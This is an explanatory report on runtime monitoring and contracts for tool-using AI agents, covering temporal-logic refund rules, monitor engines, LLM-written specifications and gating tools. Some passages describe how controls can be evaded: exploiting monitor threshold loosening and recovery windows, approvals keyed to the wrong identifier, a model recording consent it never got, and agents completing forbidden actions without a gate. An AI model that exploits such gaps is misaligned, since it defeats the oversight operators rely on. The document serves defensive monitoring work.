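This requires every refund on an order *o* to come after an approval for the same order. If approvals should expire after a day, the shop instead writes ONCE[0, 24 h], which holds only if the approval is at most 24 hours old.

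The logic can also repair the loophole by which one approval covers two refunds on the same order. This takes two more operators. PREV φ means that φ held at the previous event. φ SINCE ψ means that ψ has happened and φ has held at every event after it. The stricter rule is:

G ∀o (refund(o) → PREV (¬refund(o) SINCE approve(o)))

Each refund now needs an approval that no earlier refund on the same order has used.

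A variable in the formula helps only if the labeller fills it with the right value. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded agent runs against five general rules, each requiring an approval before some kind of risky action. In one run, the agent searched a database, read an entry, obtained confirmation for a deletion and then deleted something. The labeller reduced this to approval(395) followed by destructive(395), and the monitor correctly reported no violation. But 395 identifies the run, not the deleted item, so under these rules permission to delete one item would also cover deleting another in the same run. For rules about who receives a payment or a message, the researchers used the actual names from the tool calls.

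### What MonPoly, DejaVu and VeriMon do

Nobody has to write an MFOTL monitor from scratch. MonPoly is an existing program that takes a formula and a log of timestamped events and finds the violations. Its user supplies the rule in the form of a violation, which for R1 is:

refund(o) ∧ ¬ONCE approve(o)

MonPoly then returns the orders for which this is true. The form matters because the answer has to be a finite list. Orders that the agent has refunded without approval must appear in the log, so MonPoly can list them. A request for "every order that nobody has approved" would also match orders that never appear in the log, so the list would have no limit.

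To check R1, the monitor has to store the approved order numbers. After an approval for order 1182, it would accept a refund on 1182 and report one on 1183. Its memory use grows with the number of approved orders, but it doesn't need to store the whole trace. A 24-hour limit lets it delete old approvals.

DejaVu also handles rules about past events that involve data. It stores sets of values as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent yes-or-no functions compactly. According to Kekatos and colleagues, DejaVu can't check time limits without an extension, so it could check R1 but not the 24-hour version. VeriMon is a version of MonPoly's core whose algorithm has a computer-checked proof of correctness. It suits a team that wants a guarantee about the monitor's own code.

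Kekatos and colleagues ran all three engines on 483 recorded attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which tool calls that look harmless one by one add up to something harmful. Each engine flagged the same 347 attacks, or 71.8%. This is good evidence that the engines apply the logic in the same way, so an operator could replace one with another for rules that both support. Whether the five rules were the right ones is a separate question that the agreement doesn't settle. The benchmark runs had no timestamps, so a shop that wants its approvals to expire needs to record times in its own log.

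### Can a language model write the formula?

Few organizations employ anyone who can write temporal logic, so they may want a language model to write it. But Dantas and colleagues, who call specification the bottleneck of the whole field, found that models often get the meaning wrong in a related task. Their main figure is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of model-written translations into a planning language were correct in meaning on one benchmark.

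The numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on translating descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal, and a separate program then searches for a plan. The researchers compared each translation with a correct one by turning both into graphs and testing whether the graphs matched.

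With no examples to follow, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time and a solvable problem 94.4% of the time, but the correct problem only 24.8% of the time. Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% on this last measure after training on the task. These scores come from only two models, so they don't show the range across the field. Many of the errors were rather technical. The models kept adding object types that the task's definitions didn't use, and ignoring these additions raised scores considerably.

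Newer models do far better on the same benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested about 60 of its problems, again without examples. GPT-5.5 got the meaning right on the first attempt in 93.2% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 96.7%. The small model GPT-4.1 mini did so in only 18.3%, so accuracy depends heavily on which model does the translation.

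A translator should also recognize when a rule can't be expressed with the available predicates. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals that employees of a software company had written informally. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available predicates, and the correct response was to point this out. The models scored 92% to 96%, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 impossible goals. A shop that asked for R4 using only tool-call predicates could get such a formula and might wrongly believe that it was checking for misstatements.

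A planning goal describes a situation to reach, while R1 to R3 concern the order of events. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, by Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), is therefore closer evidence. They took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one into LTL five times. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The sample is small. The models are also about a year old, so current ones may well do better.

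The kind of mistake is more informative than the average. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. The models often wrote that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted. That looks right, but it doesn't forbid anything when one of the conditions does hold. The same reversal would turn R1 into:

G ∀o (approve(o) → F refund(o))

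This requires every approved refund to be paid eventually, and an agent that refunds orders without any approval never violates it.

### Catching a wrong formula

Back-translation can expose such a mistake. A program turns the formula back into ordinary language, and someone compares the result with the original sentence. The reversed R1 would come back as "whenever someone approves a refund for an order, a refund on that order follows". A shop manager can see that this is wrong without knowing any logic. If a language model does the back-translation, it may write what the author probably meant instead of what the formula means. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by building the sentence from the structure of the formula. The system uses signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measurements that change over time.

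*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) automates the comparison as well. One model translates the formula back, and another scores how well the result matches the original sentence. The system also translates the original sentence several times and checks how many of the resulting formulas are logically equivalent. It then accepts or withholds the formula.

These signals vary widely in how well they work. Wang and colleagues measured how often each one gives a wrong formula a more suspicious score than a right one. Guessing would give 0.5. For a logic of spatial arrangements, with a specially trained translator, back-translation scored 0.87. For signal temporal logic, with GPT-5.2 as the translator, back-translation scored 0.63 and repeated translation scored 0.66.

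The researchers combine both signals and choose the cut-off using examples with known correct formulas. If new requests are similar to the examples, this limits the average share of all requests that end in an accepted but wrong formula. Certifying a 1% limit requires at least 99 examples, even if none of the formulas accepted for them is wrong. That might suit a company that translates thousands of robot instructions, but one with four rules would do better to have a person read them.

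Another model is a weak substitute for a human reviewer. Rosa and colleagues compared their model critic's verdicts with human judgement on 24 translations, and the two agreed on only 13. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The critic in the main experiments was GPT-4.1 mini, so a stronger model might be more reliable.

Newcomb and Ochoa advise people to check every "if … then" especially carefully. They also recommend having the translating model briefly explain each formula, and using a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. Running the monitor on a few traces with known answers is another easy test. The session in which the agent proposes a refund before approval alone exposes the reversed R1, because the monitor doesn't flag the unapproved refund.

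Once people have reviewed a formula, an organization should keep it rather than regenerate it at each upgrade. Newcomb and Ochoa compared pairs of formulas that the same model wrote for the same requirement, and only 37% to 67% of the pairs matched in structure, depending on the model. Some of the differing formulas were equivalent, but someone would have to check that each time.

A mistake that gets through review also stays in place. The gate enforces the reversed R1 as exactly as it would the correct rule. As long as the old model always asks a supervisor first, nobody notices the mistake. If the shop then upgrades to a model that sometimes skips the approval, unapproved refunds go out and the monitor reports no violation.

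## What does a contract add to a temporal rule?

R1 forbids a refund before an approval, and its monitor reports every refund that breaks the rule. But the report doesn't show who was at fault. The agent may have ignored the rule, or the approval service may have sent a garbled reply. If violations rise in the week after a model upgrade, the shop needs to know which happened, because going back to the old model would fix only the agent's mistakes.

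A contract is a specification that separates what the agent must guarantee from the conditions under which it must do so. Researchers use the term for two different things. An assume-guarantee contract, which comes from systems engineering, gives a verdict on each trace and shows whether the agent or its surroundings failed. A probabilistic behavioural contract limits how often an agent may fail and specifies how quickly it must recover.

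### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts when they build a complex machine from parts made by different teams. Each contract has a formula A for what the part's environment must do and a formula G for what the part must do. A part satisfies its contract on a trace if A → G is true, so the part is not at fault when its environment violates A.

The implication A → G is itself a temporal formula, so an ordinary monitor could check it. But that monitor would return "satisfied" both when the assumption A and the guarantee G held and when the environment violated A. A contract adds a separate record of whether A held and whether G held.

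Xiao and colleagues apply this idea to tool calls in their monitoring system, ContrAgent. They separate predicates that the agent controls, such as its choice of tool and arguments, from those that its environment controls, such as tool results, customer messages and permissions. G may use both kinds, but A may use only environment predicates, because otherwise an agent could escape a duty by violating the assumption.

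The division depends on which side produced an event, even if the other side caused it. Suppose a new model puts the order number in the wrong field when it asks for approval, and the service replies with an error. If A requires error-free replies, ContrAgent attributes the failure to the environment. So if environment failures rise after an upgrade, the new model may still be the cause.

During a session, each contract has one of three values:

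- **Idle:** A can no longer hold, however the session continues, so the agent owes nothing under this contract.
- **Fail:** A can still hold, but G no longer can.
- **Active:** neither A nor G has failed for good.

When the session ends, the contract is idle if A was false on the whole trace, failed if A was true and G was false, and active if both were true.

### When the approval service fails

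Suppose the shop writes this contract:

- A: every reply from the approval service names an order and an amount.
- G: the agent never refunds more on an order than the service has approved for it.

The table shows two sessions about order 1182.

| Reply from the approval service | Agent's refund | A | G | Contract | At fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Approved", with the amount left blank | $60 | Violated | Violated | Idle | Approval service |
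| "Approved, $60" | $90 | Holds | Violated | Fail | Agent |

A monitor that checks only G would report the same violation in both sessions. With the contract, the shop can tell that it needs to repair the service after the first session and examine the model after the second.

In the first session, though, the money has still gone out. An assumption weakens a rule, because the agent doesn't have to follow the rule when the assumption fails. A shop that never wants to pay an unapproved refund should also keep a contract with the same G and no assumption. Xiao and colleagues' refund example has no assumption either. Assumptions suit R3 better, since an agent can't confirm a refund while the e-mail service is down.

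A later fault can also shift the blame. Suppose the agent refunds $90 when only $60 was approved, and five minutes later the service sends a blank reply about another order. The contract fails at the refund but is idle by the end of the session, because the blank reply makes A false on the whole trace. Xiao and colleagues note that blame stays provisional while an assumption depends on future events. The problem mainly affects replay, since a gate would have stopped the $90 refund when the agent proposed it. The shop can avoid the problem by dropping the assumption and requiring the agent to keep to the limit until the service first sends a faulty reply.

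When ContrAgent runs as a gate, it can also withhold a reply that breaks an assumption, so the agent never sees the blank approval. It can't undo what the service has already done.

### Contracts that contradict each other

Two contracts from different departments of a shop may be impossible to obey together. If the fraud team requires at least two account lookups in every session and the privacy team allows at most one, every session will break one of these rules, whichever model the agent uses.

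ContrAgent searches for such conflicts before deployment by testing whether all the assumptions and guarantees in the library can be true together. If they can't, it lists every minimal conflicting set, meaning one where removing any single contract makes the rest satisfiable. It then checks whether the assumptions in each set can hold together. If the fraud contract assumes a guest customer and the privacy contract assumes a registered one, the two never apply to the same session, and ContrAgent reports no conflict.

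This test can miss conflicts that arise only after a particular event. Suppose one contract requires the agent's next action after a refund to be an e-mail to the customer, and another requires a note to the accounts department. The agent can't do both next, but a session without refunds satisfies both contracts, so the test passes. Requiring at least one refund in the session would expose the conflict.

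### Contracts that allow some failures

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, starts from a different tradition. In Design by Contract, a method for ordinary software, programmers state what must be true before a function runs, after it runs and throughout. Bhardwaj adapts this to agents, whose partly random choices make perfect compliance with every rule unrealistic. A contract has these parts:

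- **Preconditions** must hold before the session starts, such as "the customer has logged in".
- **Hard constraints** must hold at every step. They include invariants, which concern the state of the session ("no card number has leaked"), and governance rules, which concern the agent's actions ("no refund above $200").
- **Soft constraints** may fail briefly. A polite tone is a soft invariant, and a warning level for token use is a soft governance rule.
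- **Recovery steps** are corrective actions for a broken soft constraint, such as prompting the model again with the name of the constraint.

Each constraint applies to a single step. The contract has no "until" or "once in the past", so it can express R1 only if other software records in the session's state that someone has approved order 1182. Compared with a temporal rule, this kind of contract adds a tolerance for failure but cannot directly express the order of events.

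The tolerance has three parameters. Let H(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step t, and S(t) the share of soft ones. For sessions of a given length that meet the preconditions, an agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if:

- P(H(t) = 1 at every step) ≥ p, and
- P(every time S(t) falls below 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p.

Suppose there are five soft constraints, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 2. The agent may break one soft constraint at any time. If it breaks two at turn 4, it must be back to one or none by turn 6. Each condition must hold in at least 95% of sessions. Because each condition may fail in a different 5% of sessions, both may hold together in as few as 90% of sessions.

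The probability p applies to the agent running a particular model. To show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99 for hard constraints, the shop needs 299 independent sessions without a hard violation, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If it replaces the model, it needs another 299 sessions with the new one. Bhardwaj's main experiment ran 30 sessions per model under the contract. Even if those sessions were independent and had no violations, they would show only that p is at least about 0.90. For the same reason, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes retesting the contract after every change of model or prompt. Detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes roughly 100 runs per scenario.

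Recovery can make unrepaired violations much less likely. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99 completes 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the agent completes the 100 steps with no unrepaired violation about 95% of the time.

That repair rate also depends on the model. Bhardwaj used the same contract and re-prompting method with four models in 12-turn sessions. Recovery always succeeded with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only half the time with Llama 3.3 70B and 17% of the time with Mistral Large 3. At a 17% repair rate, the agent in the example would get through only 43% of its sessions.

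The evidence that these contracts improve behaviour is weak. Across seven models giving financial advice, average hard compliance was 97.3% with a contract and 96.1% without. GPT-4o mini, one of the seven, judged whether each constraint held, and the software logged hard violations without blocking them. Sessions with a contract averaged 6.15 soft violations, against 0.10 without. Bhardwaj argues that the contract made existing violations visible, but also reports replaying the sessions without a contract through the same evaluator, which would mean that agents broke fewer soft constraints without one. The follow-up paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), says instead that the comparison group was set up in a way that was bound to detect almost no violations. Under either explanation, the figures don't show that contracts made agents keep soft constraints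 more often.

### Does recovery keep drift within bounds?

Bhardwaj uses "drift" for an agent's movement away from its contract during a session, not for a difference between model versions. The drift score D runs from 0 to 1:

D = 0.6 × (weighted share of constraints broken) + 0.4 × (difference between recent and reference actions)

The weights are the defaults from Bhardwaj and colleagues' second paper. The reference records how often a compliant agent used each action. The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of frequencies match and 1 when they don't overlap.

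A model upgrade can raise this score without any violation. If a new model breaks no rule but makes 70% of its calls to a tool the old model never used, and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is about 0.49 and the drift score about 0.2. The highest drift Bhardwaj recorded in the 12-turn sessions was 0.264, so a harmless change of method could look almost as serious. Recording a new reference would fix this, but the shop would first have to confirm that the new model was behaving well.

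The Drift Bounds Theorem describes what happens to D over time. It assumes that drift follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW,

where α is a steady push away from the contract, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. The correction grows with the drift, so the two forces balance when α = γD. In the long run, D then has a normal distribution with mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ). The chance that it exceeds its mean by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²).

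The main condition, γ > α, keeps average drift below 1, which is a weak guarantee because drift (D) can't exceed 1 by definition. The ratio α/γ matters more because it determines where average drift settles. If α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2 per turn, average drift settles at 0.1. If a new model changes these to 0.03 and 0.1, it still meets the condition, but its average drift settles at 0.3, three times as high.

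A model upgrade doesn't affect the algebra, but it undermines most of the assumptions behind it. The theorem requires α, γ and σ to be constant, and a new model can change all three. Bhardwaj calls γ a setting the contract's designer controls, but the recovery rates above suggest it also depends on how well the model responds to correction. The new model's drift may not follow the equation, and the reference actions come from the old model.

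The equation's fit is doubtful even for the models tested. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by turn 12. Bhardwaj reads this as bounded drift. But under the equation, average drift that starts below its long-run level should rise fastest at first and then level off, the opposite of what happened. The second paper restates the theorem without estimating α, γ or σ, and describes the condition γ > α as a theoretical statement.

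### Two agents on one model

A shop might add a second agent to check the first one's refunds. Bhardwaj's first paper gives conditions for combining their contracts. The first agent's output must have the right type and meet the second agent's preconditions, even after a recovery step. The first agent's rules also must not allow an action that the second agent's rules forbid. To combine the probabilities, Bhardwaj assumes that, given valid input, the second agent's success doesn't depend on what happened inside the first. The chance that both succeed is then at least the first agent's chance of success times the second's times the chance that the handover works.

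Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that independence assumption in the second paper. They gave two copies of one model, Mistral Small 24B, 6,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and scored the results with ordinary code. The first copy failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the tasks that at least one copy failed, both failed 90.0%.

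The second copy worked from the first one's output, so a single error could have spoiled both results. But the researchers found the same pattern when the agents worked separately. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the link between their failures, and whether that model came from the same company made no consistent difference. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of different blind spots from the effect of different skill.

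Multiplying the probabilities is safe when both agents must succeed, because the result is too pessimistic. For these two success rates it predicts 38.1%, but both copies succeeded on 59.7% of tasks. It isn't safe when the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes. Both miss the same problem far more often than expected, so the result is too optimistic.

Without the assumption that agents fail independently, there can be no guarantee that they ever all succeed together. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time might each fail on a different quarter of the tasks, so they would never all succeed on the same task. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore measure how often pairs and triples of agents succeed on the same task. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, assigns probabilities to the 16 possible combinations of success and failure and finds the lowest chance of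 all four succeeding that fits the measurements and their margins of error. On 717 tasks, this guaranteed minimum was 24.6% using data on single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when triples were added. The observed rate was 53.3%.

The guarantee covers only the tasks, arrangement of agents and model versions that were measured. "Model upgrades invalidate it," Bhardwaj and colleagues write. An upgrade can also make a checking agent less useful. If the shop moves an agent and its checker from two different models to the same new one, they will probably fail in the same way more often, even though neither contract has changed.

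### Can an attacker exploit recovery?

Some monitors adjust their own thresholds as they run. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that these monitors should only tighten their thresholds. An attacker who learns what makes a monitor loosen a threshold can create those conditions and then act under the looser limit. In their design, RiskGate, the automatic controller may only keep a threshold, tighten it or stop the agent.

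Bhardwaj's design is a partial answer. It provides recovery steps for soft constraints but not for hard ones. These steps range from changing the prompt and reducing the agent's autonomy to calling in a person or ending the session, and none of them loosens the constraint.

The recovery window can be exploited in a similar way, however. With k = 3, an agent can repeatedly break its soft constraints for three steps and comply for one, and still satisfy the contract. An attacker who could steer the agent could keep it violating them three quarters of the time. Any constraint an attacker would want to break should therefore be a hard constraint.

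Allowing thresholds only to tighten also has a drawback. Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop in which strict thresholds cause more blocks, which count as more anomalies and so seem to justify the strict thresholds. Harmless changes in behavior after a model upgrade could start such a loop, and the automatic controller could not undo it. Marín and Chaudhary leave experiments to later work, so it's unclear how serious this would be in practice.

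### Budgets and acceptable outcomes

Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes contracts that limit the resources an agent may use, such as tokens, time and money. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it gives other agents must fit within its own. Software can track this usage whichever model runs, though a wordier model will reach the limit sooner. Stopping a model in the middle of a response requires support from the provider, so a single long response may exceed the limit.

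*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (November 2026) describes a design-by-contract method that defines a class of acceptable outcomes instead of one correct answer or sequence of tool calls. For a refund request, that class might include paying the refund, explaining why the agent can't decide, and passing the case to a person. A new model that reaches one of these outcomes through different steps still passes. The method also lets an organisation keep its operating limits in a separate file with its own version number, so a shop could lower its refund limit without rewriting the contract.

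### A verdict on a trace or a rate for a model

Like any fixed rule, an assume-guarantee contract applies the same test to traces from any model, which is why Xiao and colleagues can use one contract library with many models. Suppose the old model tries to pay an unapproved refund in 1 of every 1,000 sessions and the new model in 20 of every 1,000. A gate that checks every refund blocks the new model's attempts as reliably as the old model's.

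Suppose a probabilistic contract sets p = 0.99 for the same rule. The old model meets the contract because it complies in 99.9% of sessions. The new model complies in 98%, so it fails the unchanged contract. This failure doesn't stop any refunds, but it shows the shop that the new model breaks the rule far more often. With only the gate, the shop would learn this by counting the blocked attempts.

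## What tools monitor AI agents today, and what does each depend on?

Published monitoring tools often do more than check each call with fixed code. Some prompt the model to correct itself after blocking a call, some use a model for labelling, and some predict the agent's actions from records of its past behaviour. These additions can make a monitor more useful, but a model upgrade can disrupt them. Six tools from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the main designs.

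### Checking a proposed call with ordinary code

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed bank transfer. The check is a list of yes-or-no tests that must all pass for the rule to apply. In the paper's example, the software pauses any transfer to someone outside the user's family and asks the user to confirm it.

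For R1, which forbids a refund before an approval, the shop could use the refund tool as the trigger, "no approval for this order so far" as the check and "stop" as the response. The language has no "until" or "once in the past" operator, so the check has to search the trace for an approval, which is easy enough because each check is a Python function that can read the agent's history.

AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. It can intervene before an action, after the action's result and at the end of the task. It can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a fixed action or tell the language model to review its plan and propose a better one. Only this last response depends on how well the model can evaluate its own plan, so it is the one that a model upgrade could weaken.

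Wang and colleagues tested their rules on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 risky programming instructions, and report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions. Their detailed counts show that the rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run code, or 79%. In two of the 25 categories, the rules flagged nothing because the agent had written code without the fault it was told to include. Excluding those categories raises the share to 91%. People then inspected the flagged programs and let about one in six run because they were harmless. If the rules had blocked every flagged program automatically, these harmless ones would have been false blocks.

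In a simulated household, the rules reduced the agent's completion of hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers don't name the model either agent used, so the results can't show how the same rules would perform with another model.

OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules from examples, and these flagged 87.3% of the risky code in new cases. Some rules failed because they fitted the examples too closely. For instance, one rule meant to protect configuration files recognised only the files listed in the examples. Such a rule can seem to work until a new model tries to delete a different configuration file.

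A shop may need several monitors, because a program that tracks approvals is little help in judging the text of an e-mail. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, which connects different monitors to the same agent. AgenticRV converts events from three sources into a common format: LangGraph, a framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps; the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools; and Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for delegating work to other agents. Each monitor receives only the fields it needs. A separate component combines their verdicts, for example by blocking an action if any required monitor rejects it.

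AgenticRV can hold some events until the monitors return a verdict, but it can only observe others. In LangGraph, it can hold a tool call only if the developer has wrapped that tool in AgenticRV's software. It can't hold ordinary steps inside the graph, so if a developer forgets to wrap a refund tool, AgenticRV can't hold refunds.

Ferrando tested the system on a workflow for handling computer incidents. One monitor, which ran on the temporal-logic engine Reelay, required a recent approval and a recent backup point before any repair. The other, a short Python program, checked the text and destination of outgoing reports. A script made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but the two together stopped all six and blocked no safe ones.

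In a second test, approvals came through LangGraph and reports went out through MCP. When Ferrando removed the incident number from the events, an approval for one incident let through a report about another, just as an approval for order 1182 could authorize payment for order 1183. When the temporal monitor received only the MCP events, it blocked both legitimate reports because it had no record of their approvals. A language model chose the actions in only four other runs, all with the small Llama 3.2 3B, so the tests show that the connections work but not how often a real agent would break the rules.

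Even a rule checked only by code can depend on one model's habits. Ferrando's temporal monitor accepts an approval only if it is at most six steps old, and each successful tool call counts as two steps, one for the attempt and one for its completion. In the safe workflow, the approval was five steps old when the repair began. If a new model ran one more diagnostic between the approval and the repair, the approval would be seven steps old and the gate would block the repair. Ferrando chose the limits only for illustration. A limit in minutes would depend less on how many calls a model makes.

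### Making the model try again

After a block, the agent needs something else to do. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, has the model generate another tool call until one passes or the attempts run out. Its rules use words such as "Before" and "After". R1 becomes:

Before(refund(order = o₁), True, approve(order = o₂), o₁ = o₂)

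This rule requires an approval for the same order before every refund. "True" means the rule has no further conditions on which refunds it covers. A rule can also look up facts that may not be in the trace, such as whether a refund is going to the card used to pay for the order.

For each proposed call, Agent-C translates the rule, the trace so far and the new call into first-order logic. It passes them to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Agent-C lets the call run if some continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rule, and otherwise discards it.

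How Agent-C gets a replacement tool call depends on its access to the model. An open-weight model runs on the operator's own computers, so Agent-C can read the probability of every possible next token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step). It can then go back to the start of the tool's name and generate a different call from there. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so Agent-C prompts their models again from the beginning.

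Both methods use the same solver check, so they give the same guarantee, but going back generates fewer tokens. When Kamath and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on retail tasks both ways, the model averaged 359 output tokens per invocation when going back and 600 when re-prompted. It also completed more tasks when going back (42.1%) than when re-prompted (36.5%).

They tested five models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which another language model plays a customer with a request. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model followed all the rules without a gate. It also gives the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly without breaking a rule.

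| Model | Retail: rules kept, no gate | Retail: safe success, without → with Agent-C | Airline: rules kept, no gate | Airline: safe success, without → with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% → 42.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 17.5% → 52.8% | 30.7% | 14.7% → 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 35.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
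| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

With Agent-C, all five models followed the rules in every task. This follows from the design if the formal rules match the written policy. The safe success rates depend much more on the model. A task counts as a failure if the model breaks a rule, so Qwen3-8B could not have scored above 23.5% on retail tasks without a gate. The stronger models gained less, and chance could explain GPT-5's 2.6-point gain on retail tasks.

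The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the forbidden action in five of them without a gate and in none with Agent-C.

One part of the set-up does rely on the model to record information accurately. Some policies require the customer to confirm an action first, so the researchers gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, that records the customer's consent in the trace. A rule can check that the agent called this tool, but not that the customer agreed. A new model that called it without the customer's consent would pass the check. In Ferrando's tests, ordinary code validated the approvals, and a claim of approval in the agent's own request was not accepted as proof.

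Kamath and colleagues also wrote AgentSpec rules for the same policies. With those rules, Qwen3-32B complied in 84.1% of retail tasks and had a safe success rate of 37.4%, both well below its results with Agent-C. On airline tasks, its safe success rate was slightly higher with AgentSpec, at 38.7%. AgentSpec's checks are Python functions that could test much of what Agent-C tests, so the difference in compliance may come more from how the team wrote the rules than from what AgentSpec can express.

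### Checking a plan before the first call

Blocking one call at a time can leave an agent stuck, because its earlier steps may have made the task impossible to finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a complete plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a short program with branches, such as "if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, cancel the reservation; otherwise refuse".

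Dafny, a program that proves properties of other programs, then checks that every tool call in the plan meets that tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck and that every possible path obeys the policy. In one example, an airline allows a cancellation only after the agent has checked that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The model's plan leaves out this check. Dafny finds the omission before the agent touches the reservation, and the model can then repair the plan.

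These proofs rely on a contract for each tool that covers its inputs and results. A language model drafts the contracts and policy rules, and people then correct them. The team does this once for each domain, such as airline bookings, and reuses the contracts and rules for every task in it.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and the repair attempts may run out before the whole plan passes. Soteria therefore also has a gate that checks every call against the same contracts and rules. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find another way to finish. The gate also compares each tool's result with the tool's contract and aborts the task if they don't match. This could reveal that a tool has changed since someone wrote its contract.

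He and colleagues ran 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four models. Soteria kept all the rules in every task, while the tools they compared it with reached at most 93%. Its task success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, depending on the model and benchmark.

The gate provides the guarantee, but much of the gain in task success comes from plans that the agent's model must write. If an operator switches to a model that is worse at the planning language, the gate will still block the same violations, but fewer plans will pass and the agent will probably finish fewer tasks.

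### Using a model to label events

Rules such as R4 need a labelling model. Alamdari and colleagues built TRAC, which combines such a model with formula progression. They compared TRAC with simply giving a model the whole log and the rules and asking it to find the violations.

The logs came from agents delivering packages by truck, cooking in one text game and doing science experiments in another. The rules included "deliver package 2 before package 1" and "examine an item immediately after taking it". Six models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, each served both as a judge and as TRAC's labeller. Even with a small model as its labeller, TRAC matched or outperformed the largest models working as judges. Giving the judges examples, and even the correct labels for every event, did not reliably help, so their main difficulty was reasoning about the order of events.

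The researchers produced the correct answers by running TRAC with perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors. This is fair if the formulas express the rules correctly, but a mistake in a formula would have counted against the judges and not TRAC.

Labelling errors were also common in the truck environment, where all six models labelled between 77% and 79% of predicates correctly. In the science game, the models labelled 98% to 99% correctly. In the cooking game, Qwen 2.5 7B labelled 87% correctly and the others 98% to 99%. Since the largest model did no better than the smallest in the truck environment, the problem may lie in how the researchers defined the predicates for the labeller.

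Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter judge model that checks each call against a policy written in ordinary English and either allows or blocks it. With DynaGuard checking its calls, Qwen3-32B followed the retail rules in 77.1% of tasks, but its safe success rate fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. DynaGuard allowed many violations and also interfered with the agent's work.

To find out why judges struggle, Alamdari and colleagues wrote artificial logs in which each line described a random animal, shape, colour and number. The labels were obvious, and a model couldn't guess what would come next from experience. The simple rule required one event and then, at some later point, another. The complex rule allowed 16 different sequences of events. For each rule, the researchers varied one feature of the log or the task at a time:

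| What they varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models got worse from about 10 steps and fell almost to guessing; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models also got worse |
| Number of rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models got clearly worse | The strongest models also got worse |
| Number of things described in each step | Smaller models got worse; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models also got worse |

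Rewriting the rule in more precise English, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably help either. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. Current models would probably do better, and a judge that can run code could simply run a monitor.

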